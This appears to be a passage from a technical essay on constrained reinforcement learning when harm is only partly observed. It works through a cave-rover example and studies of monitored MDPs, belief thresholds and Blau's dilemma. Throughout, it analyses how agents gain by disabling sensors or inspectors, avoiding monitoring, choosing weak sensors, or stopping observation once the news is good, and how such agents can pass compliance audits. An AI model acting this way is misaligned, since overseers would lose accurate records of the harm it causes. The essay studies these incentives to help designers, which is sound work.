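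The same thing happened in the paper's experiments, which used a grid of nine cells. The goal had a reward of 1, some cells had a penalty of 10, and 0.2 was deducted for each step on which the agent observed the reward. Agents that treated missing rewards as zero walked over the penalty cells without monitoring, then requested monitoring at the goal to see the positive reward. Agents that discarded every step with a missing reward always requested monitoring. In a version where a button switched the monitor on and off, these agents acted at random whenever it was off, because they had learned nothing about those situations.

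A third kind of agent kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each action in each cell and used that average whenever a reward was missing. It learned the best behaviour in all three versions of the grid. The paper proves that this method works if the agent can keep returning to every situation, can sometimes see the reward for every action, and never receives a false reward from the monitor.

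The successful agents also stopped requesting monitoring once they had learned the rewards, because it had a fee and they had nothing more to learn from it. They still avoided the penalty cells without monitoring, and this behaviour distinguished them from agents that were hiding harm, which a count of monitoring requests would not have done.

Treating missing rewards as zero can even make an agent seek monitoring. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained neural networks to water plants in a simulated room. Watering a dry plant earned 1, overwatering lost 1, and each request for monitoring subtracted 0.2. The agents that treated missing rewards as zero learned to ask for monitoring constantly, because a competent agent in this room earns rewards that it can see only when monitored. The same error drives an agent away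 from monitoring when monitoring would reveal harm, so a designer who tests only on tasks with mostly positive feedback could miss this avoidance.

Even an agent with the right goal may fail to look often enough to learn. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The agent must press a button, which carries a penalty, before it can see what a coin is worth. Many learning methods start with high estimates for anything untried and lower them when the observed rewards are lower. An agent using such a method walks to the nearer coin without pressing the button, sees no reward, and so never corrects its estimate. This is a failure of learning, since the agent would do better in the long run by pressing the button once.

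The paper's remedy is to make the agent regularly try whatever it has tried least, regardless of the reward it expects. In experiments covering several environments and five kinds of monitor, with 100 runs of each, this was the only method that found the best behaviour in the great majority of runs throughout.

### Dividing by the chance of detection

A designer who knows how often a monitor misses harm can try to correct the record. If the monitor detects a given harm with probability $p$, each detected harm counts as $C/p$. On average the corrected record shows

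$$p \times \frac{C}{p} + (1-p) \times 0 = C,$$

which is the true cost. The method is well known from problems in which a system has to learn from records of what an earlier system did. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) uses it to estimate how well a new policy would do from a log of the old one's choices, each with the probability that the old policy gave it.

For the rover, each damaging trip that the inspector detects would count as $10/0.8 = 12.5$. A limit of 3 on the corrected record is then the same as a limit of 3 on true damage. The rover earns 7.6 without its own sensor and 8.5 with it, as it does under an expected-cost constraint.

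The correction fails if the agent can reduce $p$ to zero. With no inspector, there are no detected harms to scale up, so the record shows 0 and the rover goes back to earning 10 and doing damage of 5. Reducing $p$ without eliminating detection would not help the rover on average. If it reduced the chance of detection to 1 per cent, each detected trip over rocks would count as 1,000, and the average would still be 10 per trip.

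A record can take a long time to reflect the average, though. At a detection rate of 1 per cent, there is an 82 per cent chance that 20 trips over rocks leave no record of harm. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* notes that the variance of its estimate has no upper bound, because the probabilities in the log can be close to zero. For one trip over rocks, the standard deviation of the corrected damage is 5 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and about 99 at 1 per cent. An agent that learns from a short record would probably conclude that harm is rare in poorly monitored places, and a designer who uses the same record to check compliance would have no evidence against that conclusion.

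The probability of a record must also be positive given everything the agent knows when it acts. If the rover's own sensor makes the record and the rover sees the reading before choosing, the chance of a record after "clear" is zero. Counting each recorded trip as 12.5 then misses any harm that follows a "clear" reading. Under a limit of 3, the rover would earn 8.8 with the sensor on and do true damage of 3.4. It would still earn 10 with the sensor off.

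The designer also needs the right value of $p$. If the inspector finds 40 per cent of the damage and the designer assumes 80, the corrected record shows only half of the true damage. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which studies logs of banner advertising, gives a partial check. If the logged probabilities are correct, the weights used in the correction should average 1. A designer could apply the same check to the inspector's visits, whose frequency is easier to verify than the share of damage found. If a visit should follow half of all trips, each trip with a visit has a weight of 2 and each trip without one has a weight of 0. An average well below 1 would suggest that something is keeping the inspector away.

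A common way to steady such estimates is to divide the total by the sum of the weights, but a learner can exploit this. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) shows that when a new policy can choose actions at or beyond the edge of what the old one tried, the weights there become very small, and dividing by a small number raises the estimated reward. The learner can therefore improve its score by moving away from the data, with no evidence that the actions there are any good.

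### Assuming the worst about what nobody observed

The designer can instead count any harm that the record could not have shown as if it had happened. If the rover enters A with its sensor off, the record shows damage of 10 whether or not there were rocks. Under a limit of 3, the rover can do this only 30 per cent of the time, so its reward with the sensor off falls from 10 to 5.8. With the sensor on and the original recording rule, it still earns 9.25, so the value of the sensor rises from $-0.75$ to $3.45$.

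This gives the rover a reason to have a sensor, but not an accurate one. True damage with the sensor on is still 4, because the record leaves out rocks that the sensor missed. The rover would do even better with a sensor that always read "clear", because it could then earn 10 with nothing on its record. The assumption works better combined with the inspector and the corrected charge of 12.5. If the record also shows 10 for every uninspected trip through A, the rover earns 8.5 with the inspector and 5.8 without, and true damage stays within the limit either way. The designer could also make the inspection compulsory, if they can enforce it.

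The pessimistic rule reduces reward when observation is impossible. Suppose no sensor can work in tunnel A and no inspector can reach the rover. Under a limit of 3 on true damage, the rover could enter A 60 per cent of the time and earn 7.6. Under the pessimistic rule, it earns at most 5.8 and causes true damage of 1.5, half the limit. A cost computed from the rover's own belief would avoid this loss, but the recorded cost would then depend on how the rover interprets its evidence.

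*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) applies the pessimistic rule to rewards that an agent can never see. The agent looks for the policy that would be best if every such reward had its lowest possible value. In one illustration, the agent has three choices: one leads to a snake, another leads to gold bars, and the third has a result the agent can never see. It learns to take the gold, even if the third choice leads to a more valuable treasure chest.

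An agent that assumes the worst too early may also never discover what it could have observed. The method therefore sets aside some episodes for the agent to look for rewards it has not seen before. In the other episodes, the agent acts on what it knows and assumes the worst about the rest.

In one test environment, some cells had a penalty of 10 that no monitor revealed. The new method learned to avoid them. An earlier method kept visiting them because it started with random guesses about rewards and received no feedback to correct them. Across 48 benchmark tasks, the new method did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

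It also learned the best cautious policy when the monitor revealed rewards only 5 per cent of the time, but learning took much longer. The paper's bound on the number of poor decisions grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. When rewards are rarely observed, the pessimistic agent too may therefore make many mistakes before it has seen enough of them.

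In larger problems, an agent needs a less absolute form of pessimism because it will meet many unmonitored situations that resemble ones it knows. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling monitored only half of their simulated room, the agent correctly watered the same kind of plant in the other half. But it also watered cacti, which grew only in the unmonitored half, and never saw the penalty for doing so.

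To make agents more careful, the researchers trained 500 models of the reward on the monitored half, which now included cacti, and put some new kinds of plant in the other half. Training for the most cautious policy repeatedly sampled ten of the models and optimized the policy for the one that gave it the lowest score. This policy watered the familiar plants slightly more often than an agent with a single model did. It gave one new kind of plant less than a fifth as much water as the single-model agent, which watered that kind about four times per episode. The policy had no way to find out whether those plants needed water.

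## Limits on how probable harm may seem to the agent

A designer who has no reliable record of harm can limit the agent's belief instead. A belief-threshold constraint allows an action only while the believed probability of harm is at or below a set level. If $h(b,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ does harm under belief $b$, and $\delta$ is the level, the agent may take $a$ only when

$$h(b,a) \le \delta.$$

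Under this rule, an agent has to count the harm it expects, whether or not anyone would notice that harm, so disabling a recorder does not help it. But the agent can still influence what the rule permits by choosing what to observe, because its belief depends on what it has observed.

Some robot planners use rules of this kind. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) require the robot's believed probability of being somewhere safe to stay at or above a set level at every step of a plan. They allow a probability of at most $\epsilon$ that future observations will lead to beliefs that break this requirement. They propose the rule as an alternative to chance constraints, which average over those observations. In the later *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*,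 Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) remove the tolerance $\epsilon$, so every belief the robot might reach has to meet the requirement. They call an action dangerous if the robot believes it is dangerous, whatever the true state.

### Why beliefs average out

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect an observation to move its belief in a particular direction. Suppose that observing changes nothing except what the agent knows, and let $Z(s,o)$ be the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$. After observing $o$, the agent's belief in $s$ is $b_o(s) = Z(s,o)\,b(s)/P(o)$. Averaged over everything the agent might observe, this is

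$$\sum_o P(o)\,b_o(s) = \sum_o Z(s,o)\,b(s) = b(s),$$

because the probabilities of the different observations in any one state add up to 1. The expected belief after looking equals the belief before looking. If one reading would lower the believed risk, another must raise it.

When a robot moves and then observes, its belief after the move but before the observation equals the average of the beliefs it might hold afterward, weighted by their probability. Zhitnikov and Indelman use this to prove that if the believed probability of safety is too low before the observation, at least one possible observation will leave it too low. The probability can also be high enough before the observation and too low after some possible observations, so their planner checks it at both points.

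A limit on how probable harm may seem gives an agent a reason to avoid information about safety. If the agent's current belief is within the limit, it is already allowed to act, so new information can only take that permission away. Under a limit on expected cost, the agent could keep its permission by ignoring the information and acting on its old belief. This doesn't work under a limit on probability, because that limit applies to whatever the agent currently believes.

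The version without a tolerance can forbid a move because a sensor is on. Suppose the required probability of safety is 90 per cent, and a robot believes that the spot it might move to is safe with probability 95 per cent. With a perfect sensor running, the robot has a 5 per cent chance of finding on arrival that the spot is unsafe, so the planner has to discard the move. With the sensor off, the robot's belief on arrival is still 95 per cent, so the planner allows the move. A tolerance of 10 per cent would allow it in both cases.

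### The two tunnels with a threshold of 0.5

Suppose the cave rover may enter tunnel A only while it believes the probability of rocks is at most 0.5. The rewards are 10 for A and 4 for B, and the sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, as before, but the starting belief now varies.

If the rover starts with a belief of 0.4 and leaves the sensor off, it may take A every time. It earns 10 and does expected damage of 4. With the sensor on, a "rocky" reading has probability $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.44$ and raises the belief to $0.32/0.44 \approx 0.73$, so the rover has to take B. A "clear" reading has probability 0.56 and lowers the belief to about 0.14, so the rover may take A. The expected reward is

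$$0.56 \times 10 + 0.44 \times 4 = 7.36.$$

The rover would therefore give up as much as 2.64 of reward to keep the sensor off, even though the sensor would cut true damage from 4 to 0.8.

Now let the rover start with a belief of 0.6. With the sensor off it has to take B, which earns 4. With the sensor on, a "clear" reading has probability 0.44 and lowers the belief to about 0.27, which opens tunnel A. The expected reward is

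$$0.44 \times 10 + 0.56 \times 4 = 6.64.$$

The same sensor is now worth 2.64, and the rover would pay to use it.

| Starting belief in rocks | Best reward, sensor off | Best reward, sensor on | Value of the sensor | True damage, sensor off | True damage, sensor on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 7.36 | −2.64 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 6.64 | 2.64 | 0 | 1.2 |
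| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The incentive changes sign at the threshold and is strongest near it. The rover loses 3 by looking if its starting belief is 0.5, and gains almost 3 if that belief is slightly above 0.5. At starting beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9, the sensor has no value because one reading cannot move the belief across the threshold.

The rover's incentive to use a sensor also conflicts with the designer's interest in reducing damage. If the rover initially puts the probability of harm at 0.4, it avoids a sensor that would prevent most of the damage. At 0.6, it has an incentive to use a sensor that leads it to do some damage when it would otherwise have done none.

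A more accurate sensor is not always worse for a rover that starts with a belief of 0.4. The rover does best with a sensor that is right 60 per cent of the time or less, because even a "rocky" reading then leaves its belief at or below 0.5. The reading doesn't change what the rover may do, so it still earns 10. Just above 60 per cent, the reward drops to about 7.12. It then rises with accuracy, to 7.6 for a perfect sensor, because the rover avoids fewer clear tunnels.

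The threshold does guarantee that, if the rover's model is right, at most half of its trips through A cross rocks, with or without the sensor. When the initial probability of rocks is 0.4, the share is 40 per cent with the sensor off and about 14 per cent with it on. Both shares are within the limit, so an audit that checked only compliance with the rule would pass a rover that left its sensor off.

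### A rule about curvature

The change of sign follows from a general rule that is easiest to see on a graph. The horizontal axis is the rover's believed probability of rocks, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the best reward it can reach. This reward is 10 up to a probability of 0.5 and 4 beyond it. A straight line joins the two points on the graph that the sensor's readings lead to. Because the beliefs after the readings average out to the starting belief, the line's height at the starting belief is the expected reward with the sensor on.

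When the agent starts at 0.4, the line falls from a height of 10 at 0.14 to 4 at 0.73. Its height at 0.4 is 7.36, which is below the graph, so the agent loses reward by looking. When the agent starts at 0.6, the line falls from 10 at 0.27 to 4 at 0.86. Its height at 0.6 is 6.64, which is above the graph, so the agent gains reward by looking.

In symbols, let $V(b)$ be the best reward the agent can reach when it has to act on belief $b$. The value of a free observation is

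$$\sum_o P(o)\,V(b_o) - V(b).$$

This is never negative, for any starting belief and any signal, exactly when $V$ is convex. The geometric form of Good's proof shows that convexity is sufficient. If $V$ is not convex, some line segment between two points on its graph passes below the graph at some belief. An agent that starts at that belief would lose on average by receiving a signal that moves its belief to one end of the segment or the other.

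This last step needs such a signal to exist. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), an economics paper about influencing people by choosing what they find out, proves that it does. If a set of beliefs $b_o$, with probabilities $P(o)$, averages to the starting belief $b$, then a signal that gives reading $o$ in state $s$ with probability $b_o(s)P(o)/b(s)$ produces exactly those beliefs. Bayes' rule requires only that the later beliefs average to $b$.

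The same reasoning applies if the rover's penalty for entering A depends on how probable it thinks the rocks are. The table compares three such penalties for a rover that initially assigns the rocks a probability of 0.5 and enters A whatever the sensor reads. Each penalty is 0 when the rover is sure that A is clear and 10 when it is sure that A is rocky.

| Penalty at belief $b$ | Shape | Penalty, sensor off | Average penalty, sensor on |
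|---|---|---|---|
| $10b^2$ | Convex | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| $10b$ | Linear | 5 | 5 |
| $10\sqrt{b}$ | Concave | 7.07 | 6.71 |

Under the convex penalty, each extra point of suspicion adds more than the one before, so an alarming reading raises the penalty by more than a reassuring one lowers it. Reading the sensor therefore raises the rover's average penalty by 0.9. Under the concave penalty, which flattens out as suspicion grows, reading the sensor lowers the average by 0.36. The linear penalty is the ordinary expected penalty for true damage, and reading the sensor does not change its average.

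If the rover can choose its tunnel after the reading, it can also use the information. The sensor then raises the rover's payoff, its reward minus the penalty, from 5 to 6 with the linear penalty and from 4 to 4.76 with the concave one. With the convex penalty, the payoff falls from 7.5 to 6.8, because the chance to switch to B after a "rocky" reading recovers only 0.2 of the 0.9 loss. A convex penalty does not always make the rover avoid the sensor, though. From a starting belief of 0.7, the sensor raises the payoff under the convex penalty from 5.1 to about 5.8, because the chance to switch tunnels is worth more than the extra penalty.

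A threshold works like a penalty that is zero up to a probability of 0.5 and then jumps high enough to rule A out. The penalty is neither convex nor concave, because a straight line from a point before the jump to a point after it lies above the penalty before the jump and below it afterwards. The same rule therefore gives a rover a reason to avoid information when harm seems 0.4 probable and to seek it when harm seems 0.6 probable.

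### Rewards that depend on belief

Researchers have studied belief-dependent rewards for a different purpose, usually to make agents gather information. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues) considers tasks such as surveillance, where the aim is to know where a hidden object is. A robot can know this without seeing the object if it has checked every other place. An ordinary POMDP reward depends only on the state and the action, so it cannot express that aim. The paper replaces it with a reward $\rho(b,a)$ that can be any function of the belief.

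The ordinary expected reward is the special case in which $\rho$ is linear in the belief. Araya-López and colleagues prove that if $\rho$ is convex, the value function is convex at every time step. By the rule about curvature, an agent with a convex reward therefore never loses by making a free observation, even in a task where it acts many times. They restrict their method to convex rewards because a reward for certainty should be highest when the agent is sure of the state and lowest when it has no idea.

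Engineers deliberately reward uncertainty in some systems, such as those for covert control and for control that protects privacy. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, points out that most rewards that are highest at the greatest uncertainty are concave, such as the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. An agent under a belief threshold also has an incentive to preserve uncertainty, but this incentive is an unintended effect of a rule meant to keep people safe.

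Methods built for concave rewards do not automatically cover thresholds. Molloy assumes that the reward is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning its steepness is limited, and shows that the value function's steepness is then limited too. A threshold creates a jump, which violates this assumption. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, give the example of an agent in a museum that earns a reward whenever it is sure enough of a visitor's location. This reward is neither convex nor Lipschitz-continuous. Their planner is designed to accept any belief-dependent reward, but their proof that it approaches the best plan requires a continuous one. A working planner under a belief threshold may therefore only approximate the advantage of not looking, or may miss it.

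### Choosing what to find out

An agent that can choose its sensor, as well as whether to use it, can also arrange to learn just enough to get permission. Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse this problem for two people. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report its result honestly. A perfect investigation leads to conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that finds all guilty defendants guilty, along with three in seven innocent ones. A finding of guilt then raises the judge's probability to exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of the time, even though the judge knows how the investigation works.

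To find the best investigation, they graph the prosecutor's payoff as a function of the judge's belief, then draw the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the graph. Economists call this concavification. The curve's height at the starting belief is the highest expected payoff the prosecutor can get from any choice of information. Revealing nothing is best if the payoff is concave, because the curve and the graph then coincide, and revealing everything is best if the payoff is convex.

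The cave rover plays the role of the prosecutor, and the threshold rule plays the role of the judge. The rover's graph steps down at a belief of 0.5, so the lid stays at 10 up to that point and then falls in a straight line to 4, where the rover is certain there are rocks. For a starting belief of 0.4 or less, the lid and the graph are at the same height, so no information can improve on 10. At 0.6 the lid is at 8.8, well above the 6.64 that the rover can get with the 80 per cent sensor.

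The sensor that earns the rover 8.8 gives an alarm in one rocky tunnel in three and never in a clear one. The alarm sounds with probability 0.2, and the rover is then certain of rocks and takes B. Otherwise its probability of rocks falls to exactly 0.5 and it takes A. True damage is 4, compared with 1.2 for the 80 per cent sensor and 0 for a perfect one. A perfect sensor would earn the rover only 6.4, so the rover prefers the one that misses two-thirds of rocky tunnels, even though it takes full account of the misses.

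Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot hide or distort a result once it exists. This assumption is strong for prosecutors and lobbyists, but it holds for any agent that updates by Bayes' rule.

A rover need not design a sensor to get part of this advantage. It can keep taking readings until it has permission and then stop. Suppose it starts at 0.6, readings are free, and the sensor's errors are independent of one another. The rover gets permission as soon as "clear" readings outnumber "rocky" ones by one. In a clear tunnel this is certain to happen eventually, and in a rocky tunnel it happens with probability $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The rover therefore enters A with a probability that approaches

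$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.55,$$

which gives a reward of 7.3 and true damage of 1.5. If the designer made it take a large fixed number of readings, it would end up almost certain of the truth, earn about 6.4 and do almost no damage. A log of the first rover's behaviour would show a great deal of looking, so a simple count of observations would not reveal the problem. The sign to look for is that the rover stops as soon as the news is good.

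### Robots whose readings push them over the limit

Robotics researchers have encountered the same jump in belief while building controllers that keep a robot's believed risk below a threshold. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a score that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The controller limits how fast the score can fall, and this limit shrinks to zero at the edge, so the robot slows down before it gets there. *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (Vahs, Pek and Tumova, 2023) applies this idea to beliefs, with the safe region defined as the set of beliefs under which the probability of harm is low enough.

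Between sensor readings, the robot's belief changes predictably, so the controller can guarantee that the belief stays inside the permitted set. A reading changes the belief at once, in a direction the controller cannot predict, and may move it outside the permitted set even though the robot is safe. The controller then steers the belief back, but this takes time, and the robot could actually leave the safe area in the meantime.

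Vahs and colleagues calculate the probability of such a jump for a drone moving along a line towards a wall. The drone's belief must assign a probability of at most 1 per cent to being past the wall. The position estimate has a variance of 0.3 before the reading, and the sensor noise has a variance of 0.1. If the belief is at the edge of the permitted set, 9 per cent of readings push it out.

The other 91 per cent of readings leave the belief inside the limit, usually with a lower believed risk than before, so the average stays at 1 per cent. By the same formula, a perfect sensor would push the belief outside the limit only 1 per cent of the time, when the drone is actually past the wall. A very noisy sensor would push it outside almost half the time, but only slightly. If the drone only has to stay within its limit, the 9 per cent of readings that push the belief outside can only hurt it,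 because it already had permission.

They respond by tightening the limit in advance. The controller keeps the belief inside a smaller set, with a margin wide enough that a reading will rarely move it outside the original one. They tested this in 100 simulated runs of a wheeled robot steering round an obstacle, with a permitted collision risk of 1 per cent. Without the margin, 0.42 per cent of beliefs were outside the permitted set and there was one collision. With the margin, both figures were zero. The robot kept further from the obstacle and took only slightly longer to reach its goal, averaging 4.16 seconds instead of 4.1.

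A margin of this kind can absorb only moderate surprises. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, study robots that have to avoid an unknown number of moving objects, including an underwater robot with sonar. An object may come into view from behind an obstruction when it is already too close, and no steering at that moment can undo the change in belief. They tighten the permitted risk from $\tau$ to $\tau - \epsilon$ and prove that the belief then stays within $\tau$ after a reading, as long as the expected number of objects in the danger zone rises by no more than

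$$\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon}{1-\tau}\right).$$

In one simulation by Han and colleagues, $\tau$ is 0.05 and $\epsilon$ is 0.04, which allows a rise of about 0.04 objects. A clear sighting of one new object in the zone would add about 1. In that run the belief sometimes broke the tightened limit but never the original one. When they added many false alarms, the score occasionally fell below zero, but the robot still kept the real objects where it should. The controller also has to bring the belief back inside the tightened limit before the next reading, and they leave guaranteeing this to future work.

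*Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) reuses the 2023 bounds and margin for sensors whose accuracy depends on where the robot is. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, instead assume that a reading never carries a permitted belief out of the permitted set, and report that they did not see this happen in simulations or experiments. They guarantee that the robot stays safe for a whole mission with probability at least $(1-\delta)^M$, where $\delta$ is the risk allowed between readings and $M$ is the number of readings. With $\delta$ at 1 per cent, the guaranteed probability falls to about 60 per cent after 50 readings. A designer who judged the robot by this figure alone would have a reason to want fewer readings, even though measuring does not make the robot less safe.

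Neither the 2023 paper nor the July 2026 paper by Han and colleagues reports a robot choosing not to measure. In both, readings arrive at set times, for example ten times a second in simulation, and the controller chooses only how the robot moves. The robot in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* has a separate controller for seeking information. Its safety filter can block that search, for instance when the most accurate readings are available right beside the unsafe area, but it does so because going there is dangerous, not because of what the readings might show. These papers are good evidence that readings push beliefs over a limit in practice, but not that robots avoid readings for that reason, because the robots have no way to refuse one.

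### What a margin does to the incentive

If the designer of the cave rover lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, the incentive to avoid information remains, but it affects rovers with lower starting beliefs. A rover that starts at 0.4 now has to take B unless it looks, so it has a reason to use the sensor. But a rover that starts at 0.15 may take A without looking, and a "rocky" reading would raise its belief to about 0.41 and rule out A. It earns 10 with the sensor off and about 8.3 on average with it on.

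A margin can remove the incentive to avoid information if the stricter limit applies only to a rover that has not taken a reading. For example, a rover might need a belief of at most 0.2 to enter A before taking a reading, and at most 0.5 afterwards. From any belief up to 0.2, a single "rocky" reading from the 80 per cent sensor leaves the belief at or below 0.5, so the rover may still enter A. From 0.4, it earns 4 without the sensor and 7.36 with it. The value of the sensor is then zero or positive at every starting belief. The drawback is that a rover with a broken sensor earns 4 from a belief of 0.4, where the original rule would have let it earn 10.

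The rule has to specify which sensor counts. Otherwise, a rover could use one that is right only 60 per cent of the time, qualify for the looser limit, and take A from a starting belief of 0.4 whatever the reading. A more accurate sensor also needs a wider margin, because its readings move the belief further. A perfect sensor can raise any nonzero belief to 1, so the limit for a rover that has not looked would have to be zero.

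## Limits reapplied after every observation

A designer who limits expected harm also has to choose when the limit applies. A limit set once only has to hold on average, but a per-observation constraint has to hold after each observation, given what the agent has just learned. Under a per-observation constraint, a rover that reads "rocky" may have to stay out of tunnel A, even if its other possible readings would have kept the average low enough.

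Reapplying the limit after each observation can stop the agent from ignoring what it has seen, so free information may lower the reward it can reach. Operations researchers argued about a puzzle of this kind in the 1970s.

### Blau's dilemma

*Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes a chance-constrained problem as a search for the cheapest plan that meets uncertain requirements with a given probability close to one. A planner with such a problem may want to know how much a forecast would be worth. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from knowing the uncertain facts before planning. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from an imperfect survey or test. EVPI is normally larger than EVSI, and *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) treats EVPI as an upper bound on the value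 of any survey.

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave a chance-constrained example with the opposite order:

$$0 > \mathrm{EVSI} > \mathrm{EVPI}.$$

Sample information made the planner worse off, and perfect information was worse still.

A planner who must meet the probability limit again after each forecast can end up with this ranking. Suppose a clinic buys a medicine each week at 1 per dose. It needs 10 doses in a normal week and 100 in an outbreak, and one week in twenty has an outbreak. The probability of running short must not exceed 10 per cent. Without a forecast, the clinic buys 10 doses and pays 10. It runs short in 5 per cent of weeks, which is within the limit.

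A perfect forecast forces the clinic to order 100 doses before every outbreak, because it would certainly run short with fewer. Its average bill rises to $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 100 = 14.5$, so EVPI is $-4.5$.

Suppose the clinic has a warning system that predicts half of all outbreaks and never gives a false alarm. After a warning, the clinic has to order 100 doses. Without one, the probability of an outbreak is about 2.6 per cent, so 10 doses are enough. The average bill is $0.975 \times 10 + 0.025 \times 100 = 12.25$, and EVSI is $-2.25$. The perfect forecast costs the clinic more than the warning system because it reveals more outbreaks.

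If the limit applies only once, averaged over all forecasts, the forecast lowers the clinic's average bill instead of raising it. The clinic could ignore the forecast and still pay 10, but it saves money by ordering nothing when it knows that an outbreak is coming. It would have run short even with 10 doses, and the limit restricts how often it runs short, not by how much. With a perfect forecast, its average bill falls to 9.5.

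The sign also changes if the clinic has no limit and instead pays a price for each missing dose. The last row of the table uses a price of 3 and includes it in the bill. The clinic follows a fixed rule in every row, without choosing at random.

| Rule | Bill without a forecast | Bill with the warning system | Bill with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on shortages, reapplied after each forecast | 10 | 12.25 | 14.5 |
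| Limit on shortages, set once | 10 | 9.75 | 9.5 |
| Price of 3 per missing dose, no limit | 23.5 | 19 | 14.5 |

### The replies to Blau

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had helped to found chance-constrained programming, were the first to reply. Their *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975) distinguishes two parts of the dilemma, that perfect information is worth less than a sample and that both values are negative. They refer to results that Blau "believes" lead to a dilemma, and complain that Blau then raises broad objections about Bayesian and classical statistics without developing them in detail.

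Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, blamed the modelling technique. They compared it with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner can correct a shortfall afterwards at a cost, much as the clinic pays for missing doses in the last row of the table. They found little evidence that people who used chance constraints took the necessary care, and they judged the technique "seriously deficient". Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”*, replied that this general condemnation rested on a very simple artificial example, which their critics had analysed wrongly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, called that issue tangential and stood by their conclusions.

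Another exchange was about whether a chance-constrained problem is equivalent to maximising some expected utility. If it were, Good's result would rule out a negative value for free information. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, used Bayesian methods to derive expressions for the expected value of sample information (EVSI) in recourse models, and obtained similar results for chance-constrained models. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that Jagannathan's utility function changes the problem. LaValle argued that although free information never has negative value in the new problem, this does not refute examples such as Blau's. Jagannathan, in *Response*, gave a simple example meant to show that LaValle had relied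 on a misstated result.

Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) re-examined the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to "explain" the value of information within chance-constrained programming. *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986) took a more direct approach by comparing the best attainable results under different assumptions about what the planner knows.

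In the clinic example, the timing of the limit determines whether information has a positive or negative value. The first two rows of the table have the same limit, forecasts and prices, and differ only in when the limit applies. But the problem also lies partly in the model. A clinic that orders nothing because it knows an outbreak is coming is following a bad rule, even though information has a positive value under that rule.

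The word "value" is also misleading, because it covers only the clinic's bill. The perfect forecast adds 4.5 to the bill and eliminates shortages, which otherwise happen in one week in twenty. Someone who cares about the patients might think that worth paying, but an agent that only minimises its bill within the limit would refuse the forecast.

### Why designers reapply the limit

A limit set once can lead to decisions that look wrong by the time the agent makes them. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example that Moshe Haviv published in 1996. A system may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time, on average, in bad states. With probability 0.5, it enters a region where it will spend 20 per cent of its time in bad states whatever the controller does. Otherwise, it reaches a point where the controller chooses between a reward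 of 10 per step and a reward of 20 per step that involves spending 10 per cent of the time in bad states.

At this point, 10 per cent is within the controller's limit. But the average calculated from the start would be $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, which is too high, so the controller has to take the lower reward because of harm in a region that it already knows the system will not enter.

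Chong and colleagues also describe the opposite problem. Someone wants to spend an expected 30 per cent of their time broke at most, and has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. They have to live carefully if they don't win, but a win is so unlikely that what happens afterwards barely affects the average, so they can squander everything if they do win and still meet the limit.

Such plans can be made consistent without reapplying the original limit. Chong and colleagues show that the controller's original plan remains the best one if the limit at each point takes account of the other branches. In Haviv's example, the limit at the decision point becomes 5 per cent. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) similarly concludes that adding a limit on an expected value makes plans inconsistent over time, and that a suitable choice of state variable makes them consistent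 again. These methods explain the lottery winner's behaviour but do not prevent it.

Haviv preferred to require that the limit hold on every path the system might take. This rule stops the lottery winner, but no plan can satisfy it in Haviv's own example, because half the paths lead to the region with 20 per cent. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only the consequences of decisions that the controller can still influence.

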